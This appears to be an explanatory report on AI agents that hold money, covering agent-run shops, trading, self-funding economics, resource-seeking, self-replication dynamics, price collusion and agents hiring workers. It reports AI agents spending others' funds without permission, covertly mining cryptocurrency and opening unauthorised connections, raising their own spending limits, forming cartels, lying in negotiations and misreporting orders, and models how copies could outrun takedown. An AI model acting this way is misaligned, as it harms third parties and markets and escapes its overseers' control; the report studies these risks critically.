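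Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name from the thirteenth day of trading, describes how the agent and humans divide the work. The agent has a bank account and tools for buying stock. That week, without anyone's prior approval, it ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards and agreed to sell local artists' work on consignment. It asks a human "Board" for help when it gets stuck, as it did when the checkout software broke. Agents' reports of their own actions are unreliable (the purchasing agent at Fortune's conference recorded orders it had never placed), but this account matches what journalists saw.

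Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders told KTVU that this was unlikely. Early on, the shop had taken in only about $2,000 in total. It has two full-time employees, and if each works 40 hours a week at $25 an hour, a low guess for San Francisco, their wages come to $2,000 a week before rent or stock. According to the post in Luna's name, some customers come out of curiosity about the AI, and that curiosity will not sustain a three-year lease.

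Andon Labs employs the shop's staff itself and guarantees their pay, Lichtenberg reports, so their wages don't depend on the agent's results. That is a decent way to treat people in an experiment, but it means that Andon Labs bears the shop's largest risk. An agent that had to fund itself would need to cut hours or close when sales were poor.

The company's café in Stockholm had similar trouble with stock. Besides the rubber gloves and napkins, its agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that the baristas put such purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf that customers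 can see. The café did pass an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities.

The break-even formula leaves out this kind of waste, which a small business can't absorb for long. The eggs were cheap, but the purchase shows that the agent could do each part of the job, from finding a supplier to placing the order, without keeping in mind what the café could cook. One of Andon Labs' founders drew a similar conclusion about the San Francisco shop, saying that Luna could handle all the separate tasks but perhaps lacked something more strategic.

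Lukas Petersson, the company's other co-founder, told Lichtenberg that agents do better in simpler businesses. He thinks an AI could run a vending machine business now, something like Walmart in about two years, and health care in about five. The vending machine claim has some support, since the machine at Anthropic stopped making regular losses in 2025. But the agent doesn't break even until its profit on snacks covers the cost of the model, and a machine in an AI company's office has unusually forgiving customers and no rent.

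### Online work and trading

An agent that sells digital work doesn't have to pay for rent or stock. Qu and colleagues cite one developer, Benavides, who reported in 2025 that an agent had written and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week from a platform that pays for them, or about ten cents a post. If the agent cost a dollar an hour to run, a week of continuous operation would cost $168, leaving a profit of about $32 if there were no other expenses.

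Of these cases, this one comes closest to self-funding, but the only evidence is one developer's account of one good week. The margin is also so thin that the agent would lose money if the platform paid eight cents a post instead of ten. A platform that receives 2,000 machine-written posts a week from one author has good reason to pay less or close the account.

Trading looks more promising for an agent, because it needs no customers and no reputation. But a trader's profit depends on how much capital it starts with, while the cost of running the model does not. An agent that costs $40 a day to run must earn $14,600 a year to cover that cost. With $10,000 to invest, it would need a return of 146% a year. With $146,000 it would need 10%, which is still hard to achieve every year.

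Most of the models lost money in Alpha Arena, the best-known live trial. In October and November 2025, the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for a little over two weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek's model about 5%. The models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI lost between roughly 30% and 63%, and the group as a whole lost more than a quarter of its money. The ranking means little, because each model had only one run in a short, volatile period, and a single large bet with borrowed money could decide the outcome. The size of the losses is more informative, because a self-funding agent that lost 60% of its capital in two weeks would have to find another source of income or shut down.

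Agents built on newer models may trade better, but so will the agents they trade against. A trader who finds a profitable pattern can profit from it only until others find it, and many agents built on the same few models are likely to find the same patterns at about the same time.

### What falling costs change

The strongest reason to expect self-funding agents is that AI is quickly getting cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year.

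Suppose an agent costs $40 a day to run and earns $5. If its costs fell at that rate and its income stayed the same, it would break even after a little under ten months. After a year, it would cost $3.08 a day and make a daily profit of $1.92. The agent would not need to become more capable, but its operator would have to cover the losses until it broke even.

Some costs will fall more slowly, though. Epoch's figure covers only the price of AI performance, not server rent, paid data or transaction fees. If $36 of the $40 is inference and the other $4 doesn't change, the agent costs $6.77 a day after a year and still loses money. As models get cheaper, these other costs become a larger share and determine which agents break even.

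Income will not stay the same either, because rivals can rent the same cheaper model and charge less. In the simple example, the agent stays in profit only if its earnings drop by less than about 38%. If earnings fell 13-fold, as costs did, it would take in 38 cents a day against costs of $3.08, the same ratio as at the start.

How far prices fall depends on whom an agent competes with. An agent that competes only with human freelancers, whose living costs are not falling 13-fold, can undercut them and keep a wide margin. Once other operators notice, they can set up similar agents within days, and the price drifts towards the cost of running one. A typical agent then still meets Qu and colleagues' condition, since revenue need only equal costs, but it has nothing left to build a reserve or grow. Agents will keep a surplus only if they have something a rival cannot rent, such as an established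 audience or data that nobody else has.

Qu and colleagues grant that agents struggle to make a living today, and that this is one reason no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. But they argue that an agent can survive by finding one narrow task that pays, or by earning in some periods and living on savings in others, and that cheaper models make more tasks profitable. This is a convincing argument that some agents will support themselves, but not that most will. A market in which most agents roughly break even also has its own danger.

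### The pull towards fraud and spam

An agent that barely covers its costs honestly may earn much more dishonestly. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent with the goal of earning a steady income could try various strategies, find that some illegal or borderline ones earn more, and shift towards them, even though nobody designed it to. People already use language models to produce spam, phishing messages and other scams. Unlike ordinary malicious software, which stays as its author wrote it, an agent could track which messages drew replies and improve them.

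The agent's goal need not change for this to happen. Qu and colleagues consider agents that keep the goal their developer gave them, such as earning a steady income, and change only their methods. The blog agent could move toward fraud gradually, in small steps that each raise its income. Publishing two thousand posts a week may be within a platform's rules. Recommending products it has never tested is worse, and inventing reviews is fraud.

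However, developers train models to refuse illegal or unethical ways of making money. Qu and colleagues accept that strong alignment training, which teaches a model to respect legal and ethical limits, can rule out dishonest strategies even when they would pay better. Vendo, the purchasing agent that Fortune's journalists tried to corrupt, provides some evidence for this. It turned down requests for firearms and even for marijuana, which is legal in Arizona, where the conference took place. But Vendo was spending a client's money on errands, and did not face closure if it failed to make a profit.

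Models trying to finish a task sometimes take money that isn't theirs. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol AI Model Spent Unauthorized ETH to Deploy Smart Contract* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that an internal research model used currency from a third party's wallet without permission to put a smart contract on a blockchain. The loss was trivial because the currency belonged to a test network, where programmers try out software with tokens that normally have no market value. Although the model was trying to complete an assignment rather than earn income, it would be unwise to give a revenue target to an unsupervised agent that treats other people's funds as available whenever a task requires them.

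Qu and colleagues conclude that alignment training reduces the risk without removing it, because over a long period the agent will meet situations unlike its training while the incentive to cut corners remains. Competition between agents is a further problem, which better training of each agent may not solve. Suppose operators launch 1,000 agents with $200 each and then leave them alone. Each agent costs $5 a day to run, and honest work earns $4 a day. Training succeeds in 990 agents, which only do honest work, but the other ten turn to spam and earn $8 a day. After 200 days the honest agents have run out of money and stopped, and the only agents still running are the ten spammers, with $800 each.

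Honest agents would do better in some respects under real conditions. Platforms ban spammers, operators may top up an agent they trust, and some honest work will pay more than it costs. The example assumes that honest income falls short, as it has for most of the agents described here. It also assumes that the operators are absent, since anyone who looked at the accounts of the ten successful agents could have asked where the money came from.

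## How money makes an agent harder to stop

The operators of the ten spamming agents in that example could still have stopped them by switching off their servers. AI safety researchers have long argued that agents will become harder to stop as they become more capable. Applied to agents with money, the argument runs as follows:

1. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources and more time in operation.
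2. A capable agent will recognise this and act on it.
3. Money buys computing power, services and human help.
4. An agent with money, and with nobody approving its payments, can therefore keep running after its operator wants it to stop.

The first two steps come from the instrumental convergence thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2012. The thesis is that a few goals, such as gaining resources and staying in operation, are instrumental to almost any final goal, meaning that they help an agent achieve it. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that staying in operation helps because an agent that continues to exist can do more for its goal later. An agent whose job is to raise money for a hospital, for example, can't raise any more once someone has switched it off, so it has a reason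 to stay on even if it isn't greedy or afraid of death.

### Goals that reward more money and time

An agent with a small, well-defined task has little use for extra money or for staying in operation after the task is done. If it has to buy a desk for under $300 by Friday, a million dollars would hardly help, and once the desk arrives it has no reason to keep running. Getting resources also takes effort. A coding agent could in theory earn money to rent faster computers before fixing a bug, but it would be quicker to just fix the bug.

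The claim is much more convincing for open-ended goals. An agent that must earn as much as possible always has a use for more money and more time. Unfortunately, operators are most tempted to remove approval for these jobs, since someone who wants a single desk can easily approve a single payment. The agent that runs Andon Market has to make a profit, with no upper limit, and Lobstar Wilde had to multiply its money by 20.

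An agent can also seek money when its goal has nothing to do with money. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) discusses reward hacking, in which an agent meets the letter of its objective through a shortcut that its developers didn't want. In one example, an agent told to maximise reposts on X learns that insulting people works best. If that agent had a wallet, it might buy the reposts instead. Marino and Juels expect cryptocurrency to be a frequent target of reward hacking because it pays for goods, services and human helpers, which are useful for many objectives.

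### Do agents seek resources without being told to?

Today's models can easily explain why switching an agent off keeps it from finishing its task. It is less clear how often they act on that knowledge unprompted.

The best-known case comes from *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The team was training an agent called ROME with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. When a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, the team first suspected a wrong setting or an intruder, but the alerts kept returning at times when the agent was running code. *Let It Flow* reports that ROME had diverted some of the team's processors to mining cryptocurrency, doing calculations that a blockchain rewards with new coins. It had also opened an unauthorised connection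 to an outside computer. Its tasks neither requested nor required these actions, which the paper calls "instrumental side effects" of the training. The team responded by tightening restrictions and changing the training, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, which brought the case to wider attention in March 2026.

This is evidence that an agent can start acquiring resources unprompted, but it fits Bostrom's thesis only loosely. The paper doesn't report that ROME kept any coins, spent them or had a use for them. Mining took computing power away from the training, and it is hard to see how that helped with any task. ROME may have been imitating intruders, who often mine cryptocurrency on hacked servers, rather than following a plan, though the cost to the company that pays for the processors is the same in both cases.

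Broader evidence is also limited. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies on abilities and tendencies that could lead to a loss of control. They rated self-preservation, or resistance to shutdown, as "weakly plausible" based on two studies. The rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. None of the 19 studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the test, and all of them concern models from mid-2025 or earlier. Better evidence may be hard to get, because no responsible researcher would release a dangerous agent to find out whether it survives.

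*Kome pripada poslednji klik kada AI dobije kripto novčanik?* (2026), a Serbian news article, reports an experiment by Cornell and Yale researchers in which nine of ten models raised their own wallet's spending limit at least once. This shows that the models were willing to get around a limit on their resources, but not that they would resist being shut down.

### Agents that are told to survive

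An operator can make survival an agent's job, so the agent doesn't need to work out for itself that survival is useful. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes more than a dozen emails that agents from a company called iLands sent to the online magazine Futurism over six weeks. Most offered articles or odd services for a small fee. One agent, Yun, wrote that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 and that its service listing had received no orders in 26 days. Yun ran on a budget that shrank with every action, so it called looking for work "a survival mechanic for me".

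These emails are weak evidence of what a model would do unprompted. If Yun's description is right, iLands built the shrinking budget into its system, and the agent responded accordingly. The agent had little success, though, and was still looking for its first $20.

The self-sovereign agents that Qu and colleagues describe also belong in this category, because their developer sets their goal, which may simply be to survive. The concern about them doesn't depend on Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, since a single operator can make survival an agent's goal by telling it to stay online no matter what.

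Developers can test models for unprompted resource-seeking and train it out. That training may do little when an operator tells an agent to keep itself running, because the model is then following instructions. In that case, either the model has to refuse the job or someone else has to limit what the agent can do.

### What money can and cannot buy

An agent needs a language model and a server to keep running, and Qu and colleagues point out that some companies already sell access to both for cryptocurrency. An agent can also pay people to do what software can't. The website RentaHuman lets agents hire people for physical tasks. Qu and colleagues worry that future agents could use such services to recruit people for crimes. Suppliers may not know that their customer is an AI. Marino and Juels add that people who would never trust an anonymous buyer might still work for one if a smart contract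 guaranteed their pay.

But some companies, such as Amazon, won't deal with an agent even if it can pay. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan is blocking agents too. Others ask customers to prove who they are, which Allen and colleagues identify as a particular obstacle for agents trying to set themselves up on outside computers.

An agent doesn't strictly need money either, as ROME took its computing power without paying, but paying attracts less attention. ROME's activity set off a firewall, whereas an agent that rents a server and pays its bill on time looks like any other customer.

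### Four levels of independence

Even an agent that can pay for everything it needs may be easy to stop, because an administrator can still switch off its server. Qu and colleagues (2026) try to specify what else the agent would need. They define a self-sovereign agent by four properties:

- Operational independence: it performs tasks without a person supervising it in real time.
- Resource autonomy: it acquires and spends enough to keep itself running without a fixed human sponsor.
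- Persistence: it can move, copy or restart itself on other computers, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it changes its methods or tools when conditions change.

They also describe four levels through which agents might acquire these properties.

| Level | What the agent can do | How people can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with accounts and computing that a sponsor provides | The sponsor ends the program or cancels its access |
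| 2. Self-funding | Hold and spend money, and cover its own costs | Whoever controls its server or account shuts it down |
| 3. Persistent through copies | Start copies of itself on other computers | People remove copies faster than new ones start, or its source of income disappears |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also revise its own methods, tools and code | No single party can easily do it |

Under this scheme, Truth Terminal was at level 1 even when its wallet held $38 million, because it couldn't spend any of the money without its creator. The agent that earned about $200 in a week from blog posts may have reached level 2 for that week, if it controlled its earnings. Both would have stopped if someone had turned off the computers they ran on.

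The step to level 4 could also destroy an agent. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that agents on long tasks tend to build on their earlier mistakes, and that an agent which updates its own instructions or memory can break things that used to work. A human programmer can usually repair a faulty update, but a fully self-sovereign agent would have to notice the fault itself, possibly using the part of its program that is faulty.

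### When copies start faster than people remove them

Level 3 depends on a race. Qu and colleagues argue that persistence becomes practical when

rate at which new copies start > rate at which people take copies down

Suppose ten copies of an agent are running. Each starts a new copy every two months on average, and people find and shut down a fifth of the copies each month. The expected number of copies then grows at a rate of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 a month. In half a year it grows by a factor of about e^(0.3 × 6), or six, from ten to about 60. If the two rates were reversed, the expected number would fall to fewer than two in the same time.

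An agent is most likely to die out by chance while it has few copies. If copies start and stop independently at the first pair of rates, a line that begins with one copy has a 40% chance of dying out (0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4). If there are ten copies, all ten lines have to die out, and the probability of that is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. Such an agent would therefore be far easier to eliminate in its first weeks than later.

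Money limits how quickly an agent can copy itself, because it has to pay for each new copy. On the assumptions used earlier, the blog-writing agent would have about $32 a week left after running costs. If a new copy needed $200 to start, the agent could afford one about every six weeks, and people who found and removed each copy within a month on average would remove copies faster than they were created. The copies would also compete for the same readers and payments, so each would earn less as their number grew. An agent that only breaks even can't buy any copies. Competition between agents makes it hard for them to build up savings, so it also provides some protection against their spread, at least as long as they pay for their computers and don't break into them.

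### Unstoppable agents, and whether any exist

Allen and colleagues call agents that nobody can shut down *unstoppable autonomous agents*, whether or not they have money. Qu and colleagues require a self-sovereign agent to cover its own costs, but it only has to be difficult for any single party to shut down. An agent that relies on a rich backer could therefore be unstoppable without being self-sovereign, and several companies and governments acting together might stop a self-sovereign agent.

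Allen and colleagues describe two ways an unstoppable agent could arise. Someone could release one on purpose, perhaps maliciously, or an agent built to provide an ordinary service could escape its restrictions and copy itself. Instrumental convergence matters mainly in the accidental case, because someone who releases an agent on purpose can tell it to survive.

According to the survey, updated in August 2026, copying to outside computers "remains out of reach" for current models. This assessment rests on a 2025 benchmark in which models managed many of the separate steps but not the whole process. Uuk and colleagues call the evidence on self-copying "speculative" because another study from the same year conflicts with that benchmark. The survey's assessment already looks dated, since *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that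 models instructed to copy themselves did so across computers that the researchers had prepared.

The models in that experiment bought nothing, so it doesn't show whether an agent could earn enough to pay for its copies, pass a supplier's identity checks and outlast people trying to remove it. None of these works describes an agent that has kept copies of itself running on outside computers with its own money. Agents are closer to having the separate abilities this would require than they were in 2025, but the least evidence is for their ability to earn the money.

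### Harm that outlasts the agent

Stopping an agent doesn't always stop what it has started. Marino and Juels imagine an operator who tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. The agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The contract keeps taking money from new victims after the agent is gone, because in most cases nobody can delete or change a contract once it is on the blockchain.

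Marino and Juels sort the new dangers of giving agents cryptocurrency into three groups. *Autonomy* is the difficulty of halting or reversing what an agent does on a blockchain. *Anonymity* is the difficulty of finding out which agent acted, or whether an agent was involved, since blockchain addresses don't carry names. *Automaticity* is the ability of smart contracts to pay people without the parties having to trust each other, which could attract accomplices. Marino and Juels argue that, because money gives an agent so many further options, access to cryptocurrency should itself count as a dangerous capability that developers test for before releasing a model.

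Marino and Juels concede that blockchains are less lawless in practice than in theory. Exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money often have to identify their customers, stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, and the public ledger sometimes helps investigators trace a payment. Some contracts also let their creators switch them off. Critics may object that these problems aren't new, since people have run pyramid schemes on blockchains for years. Marino and Juels reply that agents work at a larger scale, make errors and pursue intermediate goals that nobody gave them. Still, a human swindler's contract is just as hard to remove as an agent's, so agents mainly change how many such contracts there might be and whether anyone intended them.

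### Objections to the whole idea

The companies that supply models and servers can cut off self-sovereign agents, so many people doubt that such agents will ever matter. If every copy of an agent uses a model on the model developer's servers, the developer can stop them all at once by closing their accounts. To avoid this, the agent would have to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and each copy would need hardware powerful enough to run the whole model. Qu and colleagues reply that agents can spread across several providers and countries, so central control affects how common they are but not whether they exist.

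Hosting providers can slow an agent's copying by checking customers' identities, and they can remove copies sooner by responding to complaints. If these measures together make removal faster than copying, the agent and all its copies eventually disappear. But a few careless providers could be enough to keep some copies running, even if the largest companies have strict rules.

It is also unclear why a developer would give up control of an agent that makes money. Qu and colleagues answer that an agent that doesn't depend on any one platform is less likely to lose its income when a platform suspends its account. But a developer could protect that income by making the agent independent of platforms and still be able to switch it off.

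Qu and colleagues expect the first such agents to leave their developers some control. They describe three ways to handle the copies' money. Each copy could have its own wallet, all copies could share one with the developer, or each could keep what it needs and pass on part of its surplus, like a tax. They think the shared wallet and the tax will probably come first, because both pay the developer. With a shared wallet, the developer can withdraw the money and leave the copies unable to pay their running costs.

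Profit isn't the only motive for releasing an agent. Qu and colleagues note that Bitcoin and the World Wide Web began as experiments, and somebody might release an agent in the same spirit, or out of malice. Such people may be very rare, and one objection is that a handful of self-sovereign agents wouldn't do much harm. Qu and colleagues compare these agents to early computer viruses and botnets (networks of hijacked computers), which also looked marginal at first. The comparison is a little unfair, because many viruses never spread and people have forgotten them.

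Rare agents matter mainly if they can multiply, because then they won't stay rare. At the rates in the example above, ten copies would become more than 360 within a year. An agent that can't multiply is roughly as dangerous as one determined spammer, and its host can remove it.

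## Influence over prices, competitors and workers

Even without copying itself, an agent that buys and sells can change the prices paid by people who have never dealt with it. It can do this through price impact, market power, manipulation or collusion, which require very different amounts of money.

Price impact is the change in market price caused by a trade. It grows with the size of the trade relative to the market, so moving the price of a major currency takes an enormous sum, while a few hundred dollars may move the price of a new memecoin. Market power is the ability to keep a price above the competitive level without losing too many customers. It usually comes from a large market share or control of something rivals need, and both are expensive to acquire except in very small markets.

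Manipulation means using trades or claims to mislead others about what something is worth, and profiting from their reaction. Collusion means that competitors keep prices high together instead of undercutting each other. Neither requires a large sum of money, but manipulation works only if others follow the manipulator's lead, and collusion only if rivals cooperate.

### A trade in a small market

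Many cryptocurrency tokens trade through a pool, a smart contract that holds tokens and dollar stablecoins and lets anyone exchange one for the other. In a common design, the contract keeps the product of the two amounts constant, and the price of a token is the number of dollars in the pool divided by the number of tokens. For example, if a pool holds $100,000 and 100,000 tokens, a token costs $1, ignoring fees.

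Suppose a trading pool holds $100,000 and 100,000 tokens, which makes the price $1 per token, and its rules keep the product of those two amounts constant. An agent spends $10,000 on tokens. The pool now holds $110,000, so it must hold 90,909 tokens. The agent receives the other 9,091, at an average price of $1.10. The new price is $110,000 ÷ 90,909 = $1.21, a rise of 21%.

At that price the agent's tokens seem to be worth $11,000. But if the agent sells them immediately, the sale lowers the price by as much as the purchase raised it, and the agent gets back exactly $10,000.

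Now suppose other traders notice the rise and buy tokens for $20,000 before the agent sells. They receive 13,986 tokens and push the price to $1.69. The agent then sells for about $13,740, a profit of $3,740. If the followers sell next, they get about $16,260, so they lose the same $3,740 that the agent gained.

The profit depends much more on the followers than on the agent's own stake. With $100 instead of $10,000, the agent would have raised the price by only 0.2%, but the same $20,000 from followers would have turned its $100 into about $144, a return of 44% compared with 37% on the larger trade. An agent with a following can also profit without any stake, as Truth Terminal did when it promoted a token that other people then gave it.

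In a pool a hundred times as large, the original $10,000 trade would earn only about $40 from the same followers, and fees might well take all of it. An agent with a modest balance is therefore most dangerous in small markets, where the other traders are often amateurs.

### Collusion that nobody ordered

People who fix prices usually have to talk to each other, and regulators look for evidence that they did. Around 2015, economists began asking whether pricing software could reach the same result without an agreement, according to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026).

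Some of the clearest experiments concern financial trading. Itay Goldstein's paper for the European Central Bank's forum, *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (2026), describes a market that Goldstein simulated with Winston Dou and Yan Ji. The speculators are programs that receive information about an asset's value and learn by trial and error. Each program keeps a table of estimated profits for every action in every situation, and updates it after each result. These programs are much simpler than agents built on language models.

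If all the speculators trade heavily on their information, they move the price against each other and earn little, so a cartel would trade less to earn more. The trading programs ended up with profits above the competitive level when the market had either little or a lot of random trading, but not when it had a moderate amount.

The trading programs learned to trade less aggressively in two ways, depending on the amount of randomness. With little randomness, they learned that heavy trading would push the price past a threshold, after which the others would trade aggressively and reduce everyone's profits. With a lot of randomness, aggressive trades sometimes lost money through bad luck, and the programs stopped making them too soon. Goldstein calls the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Both make prices less informative and the market less liquid,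 so it is harder to trade without moving the price.

Nobody told the programs to collude, and they did not communicate. In a second experiment, programs that could plan ahead responded to a real rise in an asset's value by buying until its price exceeded that value, then sold at the expense of traders who follow price trends. This resembles the trade in the small pool, except that several programs made it together.

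Goldstein argues that the findings should carry over to real markets, because the algorithms have no information about whether they are in an experiment. This answers one common doubt about laboratory results, but the simulated market may still be too unlike a real one. Real markets include people with information that the programs lack, and a moderate amount of randomness was enough to make the collusion disappear. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey of the economics, cites Abada and Lambin's finding that forcing learning programs to try more actions also pushes prices back toward the competitive level.

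Language models don't have to discover collusion by trial and error, because their training data includes accounts of cartels and price wars. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which Fish and colleagues had language models set prices in repeated markets. Prices rose above the competitive level without any instruction to collude, and small, innocent-looking changes in the wording of the models' instructions affected how far prices rose.

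Competitors can also divide a market between them instead of agreeing on a price. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier simulation in which firms run by language models sold several goods. The models could remember past rounds but couldn't send messages, and each firm still came to specialise in certain goods.

Hadfield and Koh point to some evidence from outside the laboratory, at Germany's petrol stations, which began using pricing algorithms in 2017. Those algorithms were not AI agents in the sense used here, so the problem does not depend on language models.

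### The vending machine cartels

Language models that can write to each other make explicit deals. Andon Labs has tested this in simulations where each model runs a vending machine business for a year. The company's *Vending-Bench 2* scores a model on its bank balance at the end of the year. In a competitive version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location.

Andon Labs encourages the models to be ruthless, but doesn't tell them to collude. In early 2026, the company told Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, BusinessDay reports. In the Arena, that model organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and it sold chocolate bars to desperate competitors at a large markup, according to Futurism.

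The July 2026 contest put Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 on a simulated busy street in San Francisco. The models could email each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 when the others agreed, according to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes.

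In *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, a Ukrainian account of the same contest, Сизов (2026) adds that Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus complained to Sol but chose not to complain to the simulated management. When Opus matched the price of $2.14, Sol complained to management and demanded a penalty for Opus, but management never intervened.

Sol's move was tempting because undercutting the other machines could leave it ahead for months. Suppose the three machines sell 90 bottles a day between them. If all three charge the agreed $2.15, each sells 30 bottles and earns $19.50. If one drops to $2.14 while the others hold their price, it sells all 90 and earns $57.60. If the others match it the next day, each machine earns $19.20 a day from then on. The machine that cut its price first gains $38.10 on the first day and loses 30 cents on each later day,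 so it stays ahead for more than four months. But if the others respond with a price war that wipes out all profit, it would have earned more by the end of the third day by keeping to the deal.

Cartels therefore depend on how harshly and how soon members punish a cheat. If rival agents noticed the lower price within an hour instead of a day, the cheat would gain only about $1.59 (assuming steady sales around the clock), and rivals could erase that gain within a week by just matching its price. Faster software makes undercutting less profitable, which is one reason collusion might be more stable between agents than between shopkeepers.

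*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) criticises earlier studies for assuming nearly identical competitors, and finds that high prices are harder to sustain when some agents are less patient than others. An impatient agent gives more weight to the $38.10 it can gain today than to the 30 cents a day it will lose later. Distrust was also common in the July contest. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus broke 11 truces across all runs, Sol two and Kimi one.

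Knowing that price-fixing could be illegal did not reliably stop the models from pursuing it. Opus 5 recognised at one point that it could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed setting price floors and dividing up products anyway. Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then pursued it as "market stabilization", according to the news site NeuronFeed. The phrase "even in a simulation" suggests that Fable 5 knew or suspected that no real customers would pay the higher prices, so it might behave differently with real ones.

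Collusion varies greatly from one model to the next. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that in a separate set of business simulations, Opus 4.8 formed cartels in four of 12 runs and Fable 5 in nine of 12. Opus 5 then proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

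None of the three models in that September test colluded. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games they played against each other, so a model can do well without a cartel. The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is encouraging, but Opus 5.5 also faced different rivals, neither of which was running a cartel. Opus 5.5 still lied in negotiations, telling a new supplier that a distributor had charged it about a fifth less than it had really paid.

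Agents also seek market power. Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. This requires a supplier relationship the competitor lacks, but possibly not much cash. So far, such plans have been confined to simulations. The real agent-run businesses that Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* listed in December 2026 were all losing money.

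### When many agents run the same model

If differences between agents make collusion harder, selling the same agent to every competitor could make it easier. Hadfield and Koh suggest that a company might attract customers by selling agents that are good at keeping prices high when they interact. Competitors that bought the same agent would not need to communicate with each other to keep prices high.

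Identical agents can also move a market without anyone gaining, by making the same mistake together, which is called herding. Suppose 100 agents each own 500 tokens of the kind in the earlier pool, and each has a 5% chance of misreading a news report and selling everything. If their mistakes are independent, about five agents sell, and the price falls by about 5%. More than 15 would almost never sell at once. If all 100 run the same model on the same report and always react alike, then 95% of the time none of them sell, but 5% of the time they all do and the price falls by 56%.

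Each agent is equally reliable in both cases, and a single agent selling its tokens would lower the price by only 1%. Testing the agents one at a time would therefore find nothing wrong. A spending limit wouldn't help much either, because each sale is small.

Hadfield and Koh use the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010 as an example of what automated trading can do. Falling prices erased about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes, and trading algorithms probably made the fall worse. A bank might be vulnerable in a similar way if thousands of depositors told their agents to find the highest interest rate. The agents could all move the money to a rival bank on the same afternoon, even though nothing was wrong with the first bank.

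Agents that run the same model don't always act alike, because their operators give them different instructions and information, and a model can give different answers to the same question. How much this variety reduces herding will probably differ from market to market, and it matters more than how many companies make models. Agents that are all buying different things won't cause a crash. The risk is greatest when they share a broad goal, such as avoiding losses, and read the same news.

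### Agents that hire people

An agent with money can also employ people. Andon Market's staff are backed by a human company, but people whom agents hire through RentAHuman, the website for physical tasks, may have no such backing. *RentAHuman.ai* (Pereira, 2026) describes the site as a reversal of the usual debate about automation. The platform holds the payment in escrow while the work is under way.

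RentAHuman, a platform where AI agents can hire people, advertises more than 787,000 profiles, with listed locations in over 100 countries. Its example tasks include inspecting a shop front, collecting a package, holding a sign on a busy corner and choosing between designs. The tasks are usually short, according to iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026).

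The number of profiles is a poor measure of how much work agents provide, because people can register without ever being hired. Even a count of completed jobs wouldn't show how many customers were agents, since the site also invites visitors to post tasks themselves. Some of the agents will also be following a person's instructions to hire someone, which makes them more like assistants placing an order than employers.

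Agents can also hire each other. Ramesh (2026), in *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other*, reports on a marketplace where agents make small payments to other agents and build lasting reputations without human involvement. A task could pass through several agents before it reaches a person, who might not know on whose behalf they are working.

The most immediate change for workers is that they may have nobody to complain to. Suppose a worker collects a package and sends a photo as proof, but the agent wrongly decides that it shows a different package. Escrow guarantees that the money exists, but somebody still has to decide who gets it. A human manager might look at the photo again or give the worker the benefit of the doubt. An agent with a profit target has a reason not to do either, because wages, like refunds, are a cost. In the July vending simulation,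 Opus 5 paid its customers only $8.54 in refunds across six games, TechRepublic reports.

Workers may also find it harder to judge whether a job is safe or legal when an agent hires them. A photograph of a shop front, for example, could be used to check the opening hours or to plan a burglary. Workers who ask a human manager what a task is for can often tell when the answer is evasive, but an agent can give a fluent answer even if it has no information about the purpose.

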